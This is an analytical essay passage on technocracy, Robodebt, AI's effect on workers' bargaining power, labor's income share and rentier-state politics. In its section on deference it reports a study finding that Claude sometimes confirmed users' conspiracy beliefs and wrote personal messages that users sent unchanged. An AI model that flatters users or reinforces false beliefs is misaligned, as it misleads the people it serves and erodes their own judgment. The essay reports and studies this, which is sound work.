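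Many countries let central banks set interest rates in this way, partly because politicians might cut rates to win an election. Few voters can tell whether a rate is half a point too high, but they notice the results in their mortgage payments, and a parliament can take the power back by changing the law. Delegation is more dangerous when outsiders can't detect mistakes, or when the government no longer employs anyone who could do the work.

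### From Saint-Simon to Winner

The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon wanted experts to rule because he thought power should go to the people a society can't do without. In 1819 he asked his readers to imagine France losing its 3,000 best scientists, artists and craftsmen, and then to imagine it losing 30,000 princes, ministers, bishops and other dignitaries instead. He argued that the first loss would cripple the country and the second would do it no political harm.

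About a century later, the German sociologist Max Weber explained that officials gain power over a minister because the minister is an amateur among trained experts, who protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. But Weber denied that being indispensable is enough to give people power, since slaves would then have ruled the societies that lived off their work. The dependence argument needs this correction, because being needed gives people power only if they can also refuse.

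In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American writer James Burnham predicted that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class because the owners of large companies no longer knew how to run them. He also expected state ownership to replace private ownership, which did not happen in the United States. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner described a subtler process called reverse adaptation, in which people change their aims to suit their tools. For example, a school that wants to teach good writing may buy a machine that grades multiple-choice tests and end up teaching what the machine can grade.

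The continuity critique is therefore strong on technocracy. But Saint-Simon, Weber and Burnham all assumed that a technocracy needs experts.

### Markets, bureaucracies and AI

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have developed the continuity critique furthest. In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), they argue that large language models resemble two much older systems, markets and bureaucracies. Shoggoths are monsters in a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft, created as servants, that rebelled against their makers. People in the technology industry jokingly use the shoggoth to represent what lies behind a friendly chatbot.

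Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, argues that villagers can rely on what they know about each other, but a country of millions needs summaries. A battery maker needs to know the price of lithium, not how miners extract it. Officials sort citizens into categories to tax or help them, and elections and opinion polls reduce millions of people's opinions to a few numbers. Each summary leaves out a great deal, and people who fit it badly can suffer. According to Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, central banks managed whole economies through a few key figures and paid little attention to housing, which helped bring on the 2008 financial crisis.

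Training a language model summarizes an enormous amount of text as statistical patterns, which the model uses to produce new text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

Whoever chooses the categories gains power over the people in them. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon, who described how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose top-grade wheat may contain up to 2% dirt and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while dirtier wheat sells for 90 cents. The owner of a grain elevator buys one bushel with 1% dirt for $1.00 and one with 3% for 90 cents, mixes them, and sells the result as two top-grade bushels for $2.00. The farmer whose wheat was cleaner than the grade required earned nothing extra. Farmers who sold grain in Chicago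 felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the rules looked technical.

Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI is the latest stage of an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago. They doubt that it will give rulers a perfectly obedient state. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by growth figures, the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders judge officials by AI-written reports, the officials could likewise learn to doctor the documents the AI reads. Governments also have to choose between goals that no formula can weigh, such as weapons and civilian supplies in wartime. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively bet that governments using AI will be harder to control than supporters hope and critics fear.

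The point about categories doesn't depend on a forecast and applies to AI companies today. The point about control is less reassuring, because bad information doesn't stop a ruler from doing harm. Farrell and Shalizi themselves mention Mao's China, where provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain that people needed, and more than 30 million starved.

### Whether large models are agents

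Farrell and Shalizi build on the claim by Farrell and colleagues that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this. Farrell and colleagues describe intelligent agents as perceiving and acting on a changing world, revising their beliefs as evidence comes in, and setting themselves new goals. They accept that some future AI system might do all this, but compare current models to library catalogs.

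That comparison has become less accurate. Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and feeding the results back to it. The coding agents programmers used in 2026 could read an error message, work out a likely cause, change the program and test it again, repeating this through a long task. They act on their surroundings and, within a task, revise their conclusions. People still set their overall goals, but the agents choose many of the steps. Farrell and colleagues may still be right about model size, since developers also relied on tools and on training with tasks whose results a computer can check.

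However, whether AI has goals of its own matters little for political power. A minister who wants to replace an official needs a system that can do the official's work. A system without goals would suit him better, because it would have no reason to refuse.

Shalizi drew a more useful distinction in *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth. He wrote that markets, companies and states "actually run on human beings", as well as taking in the products of human intelligence. A trained model can do much of its work without people. Even if AI belongs to the same family as markets and bureaucracies, as Farrell and Shalizi argue, it may be able to do the jobs that made those institutions depend on people.

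### Robodebt

A government can automate decisions on a large scale without AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly reported too little income. It was not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

Welfare recipients reported what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked for proof that the report was right. Anyone who couldn't supply it received a demand for repayment.

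Suppose that a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and received unemployment benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported no income while she was unemployed, but the software counted A$1,000 of unreported income in each of those 13 fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she would appear to owe A$6,500 when she owed nothing.

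At the scheme's peak in 2017, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, a political party's web page (Australian Greens). The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. It wrongly collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some victims went without food, and some took their own lives.

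Many people could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that Cabinet approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The anti-corruption commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal. In 2017, another official misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman then concluded that the scheme was lawful. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, because criminal courts could not hear key parts of its evidence.

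Some staff objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, The Canberra Times reported. In February 2017 she feared that others were misleading the head of the department about the scheme, so she emailed the head, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Taylor retired that July, and the scheme continued for more than two years. SBS reports that employees felt too intimidated by senior leaders to raise risks.

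People outside the department ended the scheme. Victims went to court, and in September 2019 the government's own Solicitor-General advised that it had no proper legal basis for demanding debts based solely on averaged income, according to Lawyers Weekly. The government stopped in November. In 2020 it reduced the debts to zero and the prime minister apologized, according to APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. A new government set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission, in 2022. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, The New Daily (2026) reported. Some of them will have to wait until at least mid-2028 for their money, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

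The scheme is a good example of what Winner calls reverse adaptation. By law, payments depended on what people had earned each fortnight, but the department had annual figures and used those instead. It also treated a legal problem as a data-matching problem and left recipients to prove it wrong. Governments had done such things on paper, but automation let this one do them to hundreds of thousands of people without an officer looking at each case.

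### How readily people defer to AI

Robodebt's victims had no choice, but people also hand decisions to machines willingly. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events they had to notice. Those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag.

People may defer to anything that seems expert. In experiments in the Netherlands published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants tested in one experiment may have been more cautious because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm.

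Anthropic's researchers looked for deference in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write the main paper on gradual disempowerment. An AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest, from "none" to "severe," for their potential to give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or let the AI make personal decisions for them.

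| Risk | Mild | Severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| AI replaces moral judgment | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| AI makes personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed people's belief that they were victims of a conspiracy, or wrote messages that people sent to their partners unchanged. Some later regretted it. Moderate or severe risk was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. According to Anthropic's summary, it appeared in about 3% of conversations about law and government and almost none about software.

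Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and they gave risky conversations better ratings than others. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but people who had apparently adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied. A company that trains its AI to please users therefore can't rely on their complaints to reveal the problem. Sharma and colleagues also found that, in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the AI, its users or which conversations users chose to rate.

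The rates are rough. The study covers one company's chatbot, looks at each conversation separately and usually can't show what people did afterward. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter a great deal because severe cases are rare. If a model wrongly labeled one ordinary conversation in a thousand as severe, it would produce more false cases than the total Sharma and colleagues found for any of the three risks. But they probably also missed some actual harm, because they could detect it only if users mentioned it in the same conversation.

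The study also measures something narrower than political power, because a well-informed person who makes every decision alone can still have no influence over the government. The study adds to the history of technocracy the possibility that people will give up their own judgment, and like the result, without any official declaring a question technical.

### When AI replaces the officials

Rulers need officials to carry out orders, but officials also correct mistakes in everyday government. Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argued in *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019) that an official who meets an unusual case can reconsider what a rule is for, while software sorts the case using distinctions it has already learned.

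A language model can do better than older software such as Robodebt's program, which could only average a person's annual income over 26 fortnights. A current model could read a letter from a seasonal worker and explain why that average was misleading. It could also have compared the proposal with the Social Security Act before the scheme began. An AI system that answered the Ombudsman truthfully might have ended Robodebt in 2017, when a human official helped keep it going.

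But Taylor noticed the problem too, and her managers ignored her. If an AI system under their control had been doing her job, they could have instructed it to stop objecting. When the Royal Commission called Taylor as a witness five years later, she could still describe what she had seen. The inquiry also relied heavily on officials' emails and other documents because direct evidence was so scarce, according to its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. AI systems could leave a fuller record than officials do, but only if someone outside the department can require the department to keep that record and hand it over.

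Replacing officials with AI would also change who benefits from technocracy. Weber's officials had power over their minister, and Burnham's managers over owners, because they had knowledge that the minister and owners needed. Ministers and owners with capable AI staff could do without them, but might come to depend on the company that supplies the AI. A minister might also approve recommendations he can't understand, especially if competition with other countries leaves no time to check them. The experts would then have lost their power without anyone else taking it or the public recovering it.

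The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Some would apply to any automated system, including those to give people a clear way to appeal, publish the algorithms and have them independently audited. Others call for managers to consult frontline staff about new programs, respond to their feedback and spend time working beside them. A government that had replaced those staff with AI could still publish its algorithms and pay for audits, but it would have no employees who dealt with the people affected and could tell it what was going wrong.

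## What happens to bargaining power when AI can replace labor

Colleen Taylor's objections did not stop Robodebt, partly because her department could run the scheme without her. Employees have influence when their employer would lose something by doing without them. Economists have a simple way to calculate what that influence is worth.

### What the power to refuse work is worth

Suppose a firm earns 100 with its workers and 20 without them, and the workers could earn 10 elsewhere. The two sides would have 30 in total without a deal and 100 with one, so a deal gains them 70. If they bargain equally well, each side gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of the gain. The workers receive 10 + 35 = 45, and the firm keeps 20 + 35 = 55.

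Now suppose the firm buys an AI system that would let it earn 85 without the workers. Agreement adds only 5, and the workers get 12.5. The firm still employs all of them and they produce as much as before, but their pay has fallen by 72%. A strike would now cost the firm 2.5, down from 35.

At this point the workers could still leave for a job that pays 10. Once other employers have the same AI, those jobs pay less too.

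| Situation | Firm's fallback | Workers' outside wage | Gain from agreement | Workers get | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| One firm has AI | 85 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
| Every firm has AI | 85 | 2 | 13 | 8.5 | 91.5 |
| AI does everything as well as people | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When the outside wage falls to 2, the workers settle for 8.5, which is less than they could once have earned by leaving. Marx's reserve army of the unemployed holds down wages in the same way.

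A strong union can't do much about this. If the workers won the whole gain from agreement instead of half, they would get 80 before the firm had AI, but only 15 afterward.

AI can also make workers more valuable. If the firm could earn 180 with AI and workers, and 85 with AI alone, the workers would get 52.5. They gain if AI raises what the firm can earn with them by more than it raises what the firm can earn without them.

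There is some evidence that employers automate where workers have bargained well. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) found that automation between 1980 and 2016 pushed American workers out of jobs that paid more than they could have earned elsewhere and into lower-paid ones. Suppose a firm pays a worker $45 an hour and can't easily cut that wage, and a machine would do the same work for $40. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the worker loses $35 an hour if their next job pays $10. Automation of this kind can weaken workers while adding little or nothing to productivity.

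### Whether new work replaces the old

Workers survived earlier automation partly because new kinds of work appeared. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes a race between two effects. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers the demand for labor, and new tasks in which people have an advantage raise it again.

Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them, so they earn 60% of the income. If machines take six of those tasks, labor's share falls to 54%. People would need 15 new tasks to bring it back to 60%, because they would then do 69 out of 115.

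Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation lowered the demand for labor in the United States by 0.48% a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Over the next thirty years, automation lowered it by 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Productivity also grew more slowly, so it did less to offset the decline.

Their more hopeful conclusion, that new tasks can restore labor's position, assumes that people will be better than machines at those tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024) challenge this assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can perform every task people can). They argue that new jobs only recombine small mental steps that people already perform. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new job in 2022, but it consisted of old steps such as describing a goal, reading a result and deciding whether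 to try again. An AI system that had mastered all the steps could do the next new job as soon as someone invented it.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh rank these small tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of them. At first this raises wages, because the economy needs all the tasks and cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks require, and the extra workers have to compete directly with machines.

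In their simulations, the economy starts with 4.6 units of machinery and other capital for each unit of labor, so people supply about 18% of all productive effort. If nobody invested in more machines, labor would stop being scarce once fewer than 18% of tasks required a person. Given the simulations' other starting values, the wage would then drop to just over a third of its original level. Investment can delay or reverse the drop, because more machines make people scarce again.

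| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year but never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Fall sharply, then shrink slowly | Collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

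The results depend mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines can eventually do all of them, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If some tasks are always too hard for machines, wages can rise forever, provided automation doesn't outpace investment. A society could also reserve jobs such as priest or judge for people, and enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce.

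Limited natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh added to their model a fixed supply of minerals that earned 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stopped being scarce after 25 years. But they also found that AI that speeds up invention can raise wages along with every other kind of income.

In these simulations, wages can collapse while some tasks still require people. This timing is the most important finding for the dependence argument because it means workers could lose much of their bargaining power well before AI fully replaces them.

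### Higher wages without leverage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay but more pessimistic about power. He assumes that AI can do all useful work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which an economy needs more of to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it doesn't. His possible bottlenecks include energy, food, policing and national defense, while hospitality, crafts and the work of judges may be supplementary.

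Under these assumptions, AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs and may keep working beside AI in others, but the cost of computing limits their pay. If a computer could do an accountant's work for $30 an hour, no employer would pay the accountant more. She could still earn close to $30, because hiring her frees the computer for other work.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. With AGI it produces 2,000 and pays 80. Workers as a group earn a third more, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 4%. If all of them stopped working, output would fall by only 4%. Restrepo writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed," whereas in today's economy everything would collapse if half of us stopped working.

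He argues that total wages can't fall because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and live as they did before, rather than accept less. But they would need buildings, tools and land. If other people own these and can earn more by renting them to AI companies, the workers may not be able to afford them. Wages fall in Korinek and Suh's simulations partly because capital has more profitable uses than equipping workers.

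Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if some other resource is scarce. He replies that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of humanity as a whole, but many people own no land, whereas everyone has their own labor.

His result also assumes unlimited computing, so it is still some way off. By the figures he cites, all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But AI already does some jobs with far less computing than the brain estimates suggest, so the limit could matter less than this comparison implies.

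### What happened when labor became scarce

Workers should gain bargaining power when labor becomes scarce, and the Black Death was a large test of this. Between 1347 and 1351 the plague killed a third to a half of Europe's people but left the fields and tools intact. English landowners had to compete for the survivors. In 1351 Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers to hold wages at their old level, and courts fined thousands of people for breaking it, but wages still rose. A century later, laborers could buy roughly twice as much with a day's pay, and serfdom had almost disappeared by 1500.

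In much of eastern Europe, the long-term result was the reverse, as lords in Poland, Prussia and Bohemia tied peasants more tightly to their estates over the next few centuries. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that population loss could not explain both outcomes, and that peasants did better where their villages were already organized to resist. In Egypt, where the plague was also severe, the historian Stuart Borsch found that wages fell. Landholders there acted together to extract more from the remaining peasants, and the irrigation system decayed because too few people were left to maintain it.

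The economist Evsey Domar pointed out in 1970 that a shortage of workers gives landowners a reason to use force, because free workers become expensive. Peasants gained from the shortage only if they could move to another manor without their lord bringing them back. The dependence argument therefore holds only when workers are free to leave, as Weber's remark about slaves suggested. If institutions could keep scarce workers weak, other institutions might protect workers who are no longer scarce, though powerful people would have less reason to support those institutions.

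### Labor's share of income

The labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, is a rough measure of how workers are doing in this bargain. In American nonfarm businesses, it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It had been 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since government records began in 1947. Corporate profits rose 9% in that quarter, according to Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*.

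A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all US income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI can't have caused most of the decline. The labor share for businesses was 63.9% in early 2000 and had mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010, so workers lost more than half of the eleven points before ChatGPT existed. Part of the decline also comes from accounting, because many doctors, lawyers and consultants own their firms and tax rules encourage them to take their pay as profit. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* reports an estimate that this explains about a third of the decline.

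The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI is now worsening the fall in labor's share of income, but his explanation doesn't depend on AI replacing workers. *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) argues that spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing and factories. Data centers employ very few people for their cost, so this shift reduces the demand for labor. Krugman expects slower wage growth, or possibly falling wages, but probably not mass unemployment. If he is right, the present fall in the labor share is weak evidence of how easily firms could replace their workers, and it could even reverse if the construction boom ended.

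### Young workers and freelance projects

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare jobs that AI can do much of, such as programming and customer service, with jobs it can't. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same jobs did not fall in this way. The losses were largest where people used AI to automate tasks instead of to assist with them, and pay hardly changed.

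In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. They linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Both results could be right, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing its existing staff's pay or hours. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini saw this pattern in a 2025 study of 285,000 American firms. Those that adopted AI employed fewer junior workers than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer.

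Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers and had even created some jobs. But he also saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially those who were younger and less experienced.

Workers' bargaining power depends on whether firms could replace them, even if they haven't yet done so. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring this than employment figures do. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture and data analysis. On average, the projects had taken the freelancers 29 hours and cost about $630. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded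 on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Suppose a client tries AI first on each project for $20 and hires a freelancer only when it fails. The average cost falls from $630 to about $390, a saving of 38%, before counting the time spent checking the work. Freelancers lose two-fifths of their projects and have to compete harder for the rest.

But if all freelancers refused to work, the client would still lack three-fifths of the projects. The index also covers only digital work with a clear brief, so it doesn't measure how well AI would replace a nurse, or an office manager whose job changes every day. Even so, a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months shows how quickly a firm's fallback can improve.

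### Who would receive the income

If machines earn what people used to earn, the money goes to whoever owns the machines. For this reason Tom Davidson, who studies AI and power, expects power to concentrate rather than everyone to lose influence. He argues that owners would keep their income even if AI systems earned wages. Competition among the systems could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax what was left. Owners would then remain the main customers for goods and culture.

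This is a good answer to the claim that everyone loses, provided the AI systems do what their owners want, but it does little to reassure people who own nothing. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest 10% of American households own almost 90% of shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half own about 1%. About 42% of families had no shares in 2022, even in a retirement account.

The poorer half of Americans now receive about 13% of national income before tax. If all income went to shareholders in proportion to their holdings, the poorer half would receive about 1%. The economy would have to grow thirteenfold before they had as much income as they do today, which would take more than 15 years at 18% a year, the growth rate Korinek and Suh's simulations reach after AGI. They would eventually be richer than they are now, but their share of income would still be about 1%.

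Owning shares also brings less power than Davidson's argument implies. Small shareholders can collect dividends without having any say over the company, and at Anthropic the founders' company holds a majority of the general vote. Krugman objects to treating capitalists as one class. He argues that because a few very rich people own so much of the capital, a falling labor share also increases their political dominance. In an earlier essay, *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), he suggests that AI would have been less dangerous in the America of the 1950s, when wealth was spread more evenly.

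### Whether redistribution can last

Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns. With enough growth, even a modest tax would fund a comfortable life for everyone.

Carvalho doubts that the owners would agree. In his account, rich countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution, and elites accepted mass education because they needed skilled workers. If AI ended that mutual dependence, elites would have no incentive to support a basic income and some reason to undo earlier reforms. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, but it follows from the bargaining example, because workers who add nothing to a firm's earnings can't demand a share of them.

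A group can keep receiving large public payments without any leverage from its labor, as pensioners do. The US Social Security system pays out about $1.5 trillion a year, most of it to people who have stopped working. They can't threaten to strike, but politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits because older people vote in large numbers. Still, pensioners have advantages that permanently unemployed people might lack. They paid into the system, many own property, and nearly all working people expect to retire and want a pension when they do.

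A promise of redistribution is also hard to enforce later. Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote for this reason. Poor people could threaten revolution at certain moments, but elites might break their promises once the threat had passed. The vote gave poor people a way to insist on redistribution afterward. Workers whose leverage is temporary have the same problem. They could use it now to win a basic income, but a later government could stop the payments once it no longer had to fear a strike.

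Shares in the machines would be harder to take away than an annual payment, because canceling them would mean seizing property, which would alarm other owners. But small owners would still need the state to enforce their rights against large owners, and its reasons for doing so may also weaken if it no longer needs small owners.

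## How governments' need for taxpayers supports representation

Governments benefit when people work, because most government revenue comes from what people earn and spend. Taxes are hard to collect from people who hide their income or refuse to pay, so a ruler who needs a lot of money may do better to offer taxpayers something in return, such as roads, fair courts or a say in how he spends it. He doesn't need to offer this if he has another source of income.

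### From English kings to oil states

In early modern Europe, war became too expensive for kings to finance from their own land and the sale of offices. They began to tax many more people, who often resisted until they won concessions. Charles II of England ruled without a parliament for almost four years before his death in 1685, because rising customs revenue and secret payments from the king of France covered his costs. After the revolution of 1688, William III had a war to pay for and Parliament granted him the customs revenue for only a few years at a time, so he had to keep calling it, and it has met every year since.

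In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the same reasoning to explain Iran, whose government lived on oil money from abroad. He called such a country a rentier state, because economists use "rent" to mean income well above the cost of producing something. Hazem Beblawi later added that the state receives the money directly and that only a few people help produce it.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways oil income could protect a ruler. The ruler can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to ask how he spends them. He can also buy support, prevent independent groups from forming, and pay for more police and soldiers. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq's government employs about 40% of the country's workers and pays them twice as much as private employers do, which the center describes as an inefficient way to distribute oil income.

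Taxation doesn't always lead to representation, however. The political scientist John Waterbury found that harsh taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but little pressure for democracy. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, and Saudis still don't elect a national parliament.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could do to most countries what oil did to rentier states. Their version of the dependence argument centers on revenue. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools because educated people earn more. If AI firms paid most of the taxes, better schools would bring in almost no extra revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would lose its financial reason to pay for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument about representation.

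Drago and Laine also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI as an early sign of this change. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The closer AI's share gets to oil's share in those two countries, the less a government depends on its citizens.

Loss of representation and poverty don't always go together. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Omanis became much healthier without gaining the power to replace their ruler. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote,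 explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which can persuade an autocrat to build a welfare state. Drago and Laine object that a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when he is no longer afraid.

### Whether oil makes countries less democratic

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, rating each from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He estimated that oil lowered the score by 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola or Kuwait. The estimated effect was largest in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

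Ross's evidence that taxes explain the result is weaker. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic a year later, but the link disappeared after two or three years. When Ross took these taxes into account, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%, so most of the effect must have another explanation. Because he counted taxes on people and companies together, his test also can't show what would happen if companies replaced people as the main taxpayers, as Drago and Laine fear.

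Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil, in which case oil does not explain its lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, avoided this problem by following each country over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, and found no evidence that resource wealth made countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, they judged that at most eight had suffered politically. Ross had already reported in a footnote that his oil result lost statistical significance when he compared each country only with itself.

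Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the relationship between oil and democratization changed after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies about equally often. After 1980, dictatorships without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. The ratio rises to five if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers. The difference also appeared when they compared each country with itself over time. But the finding is based on a period of about 25 years that includes the collapse of communism, so it may not hold in other periods.

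Andersen and Ross's explanation is that until the 1970s, seven foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' property or forced them to accept worse terms, and the money went to the state. If they are right, a valuable resource protects a ruler only when he controls the income from it.

### An experiment with tax collectors

The best test of the tax bargain comes from Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The provincial government had lost a diamond-rich territory and about 40% of its revenue, so in 2016 it decided to collect a property tax that hardly anyone had ever paid. For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Weigel worked with the government to choose at random which neighborhoods the collectors would visit first. The collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer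 number on each house and asked most owners for about $2, roughly a typical household's daily income.

The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. An average of eight months after the collectors' visits, Weigel measured whether residents tried to influence the government. He invited people from 356 neighborhoods to public meetings with officials. He also gave them forms for rating the government, which they had to submit at a box downtown. About 16% of people in the untaxed neighborhoods attended a meeting or submitted a form. In the taxed neighborhoods, the figure was about five percentage points higher, an increase of 31%.

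About a third of the comments at the meetings linked taxes to better government. One person complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that bargaining is the best explanation. He notes that 86% of the participants from taxed neighborhoods had not paid, so they still had something to withhold. But about 88% of all owners there had not paid, so the 86% is about what one would expect if paying made no difference to participation. The collectors' visits also convinced residents that the government had become more capable, which may have made it seem more worth talking to.

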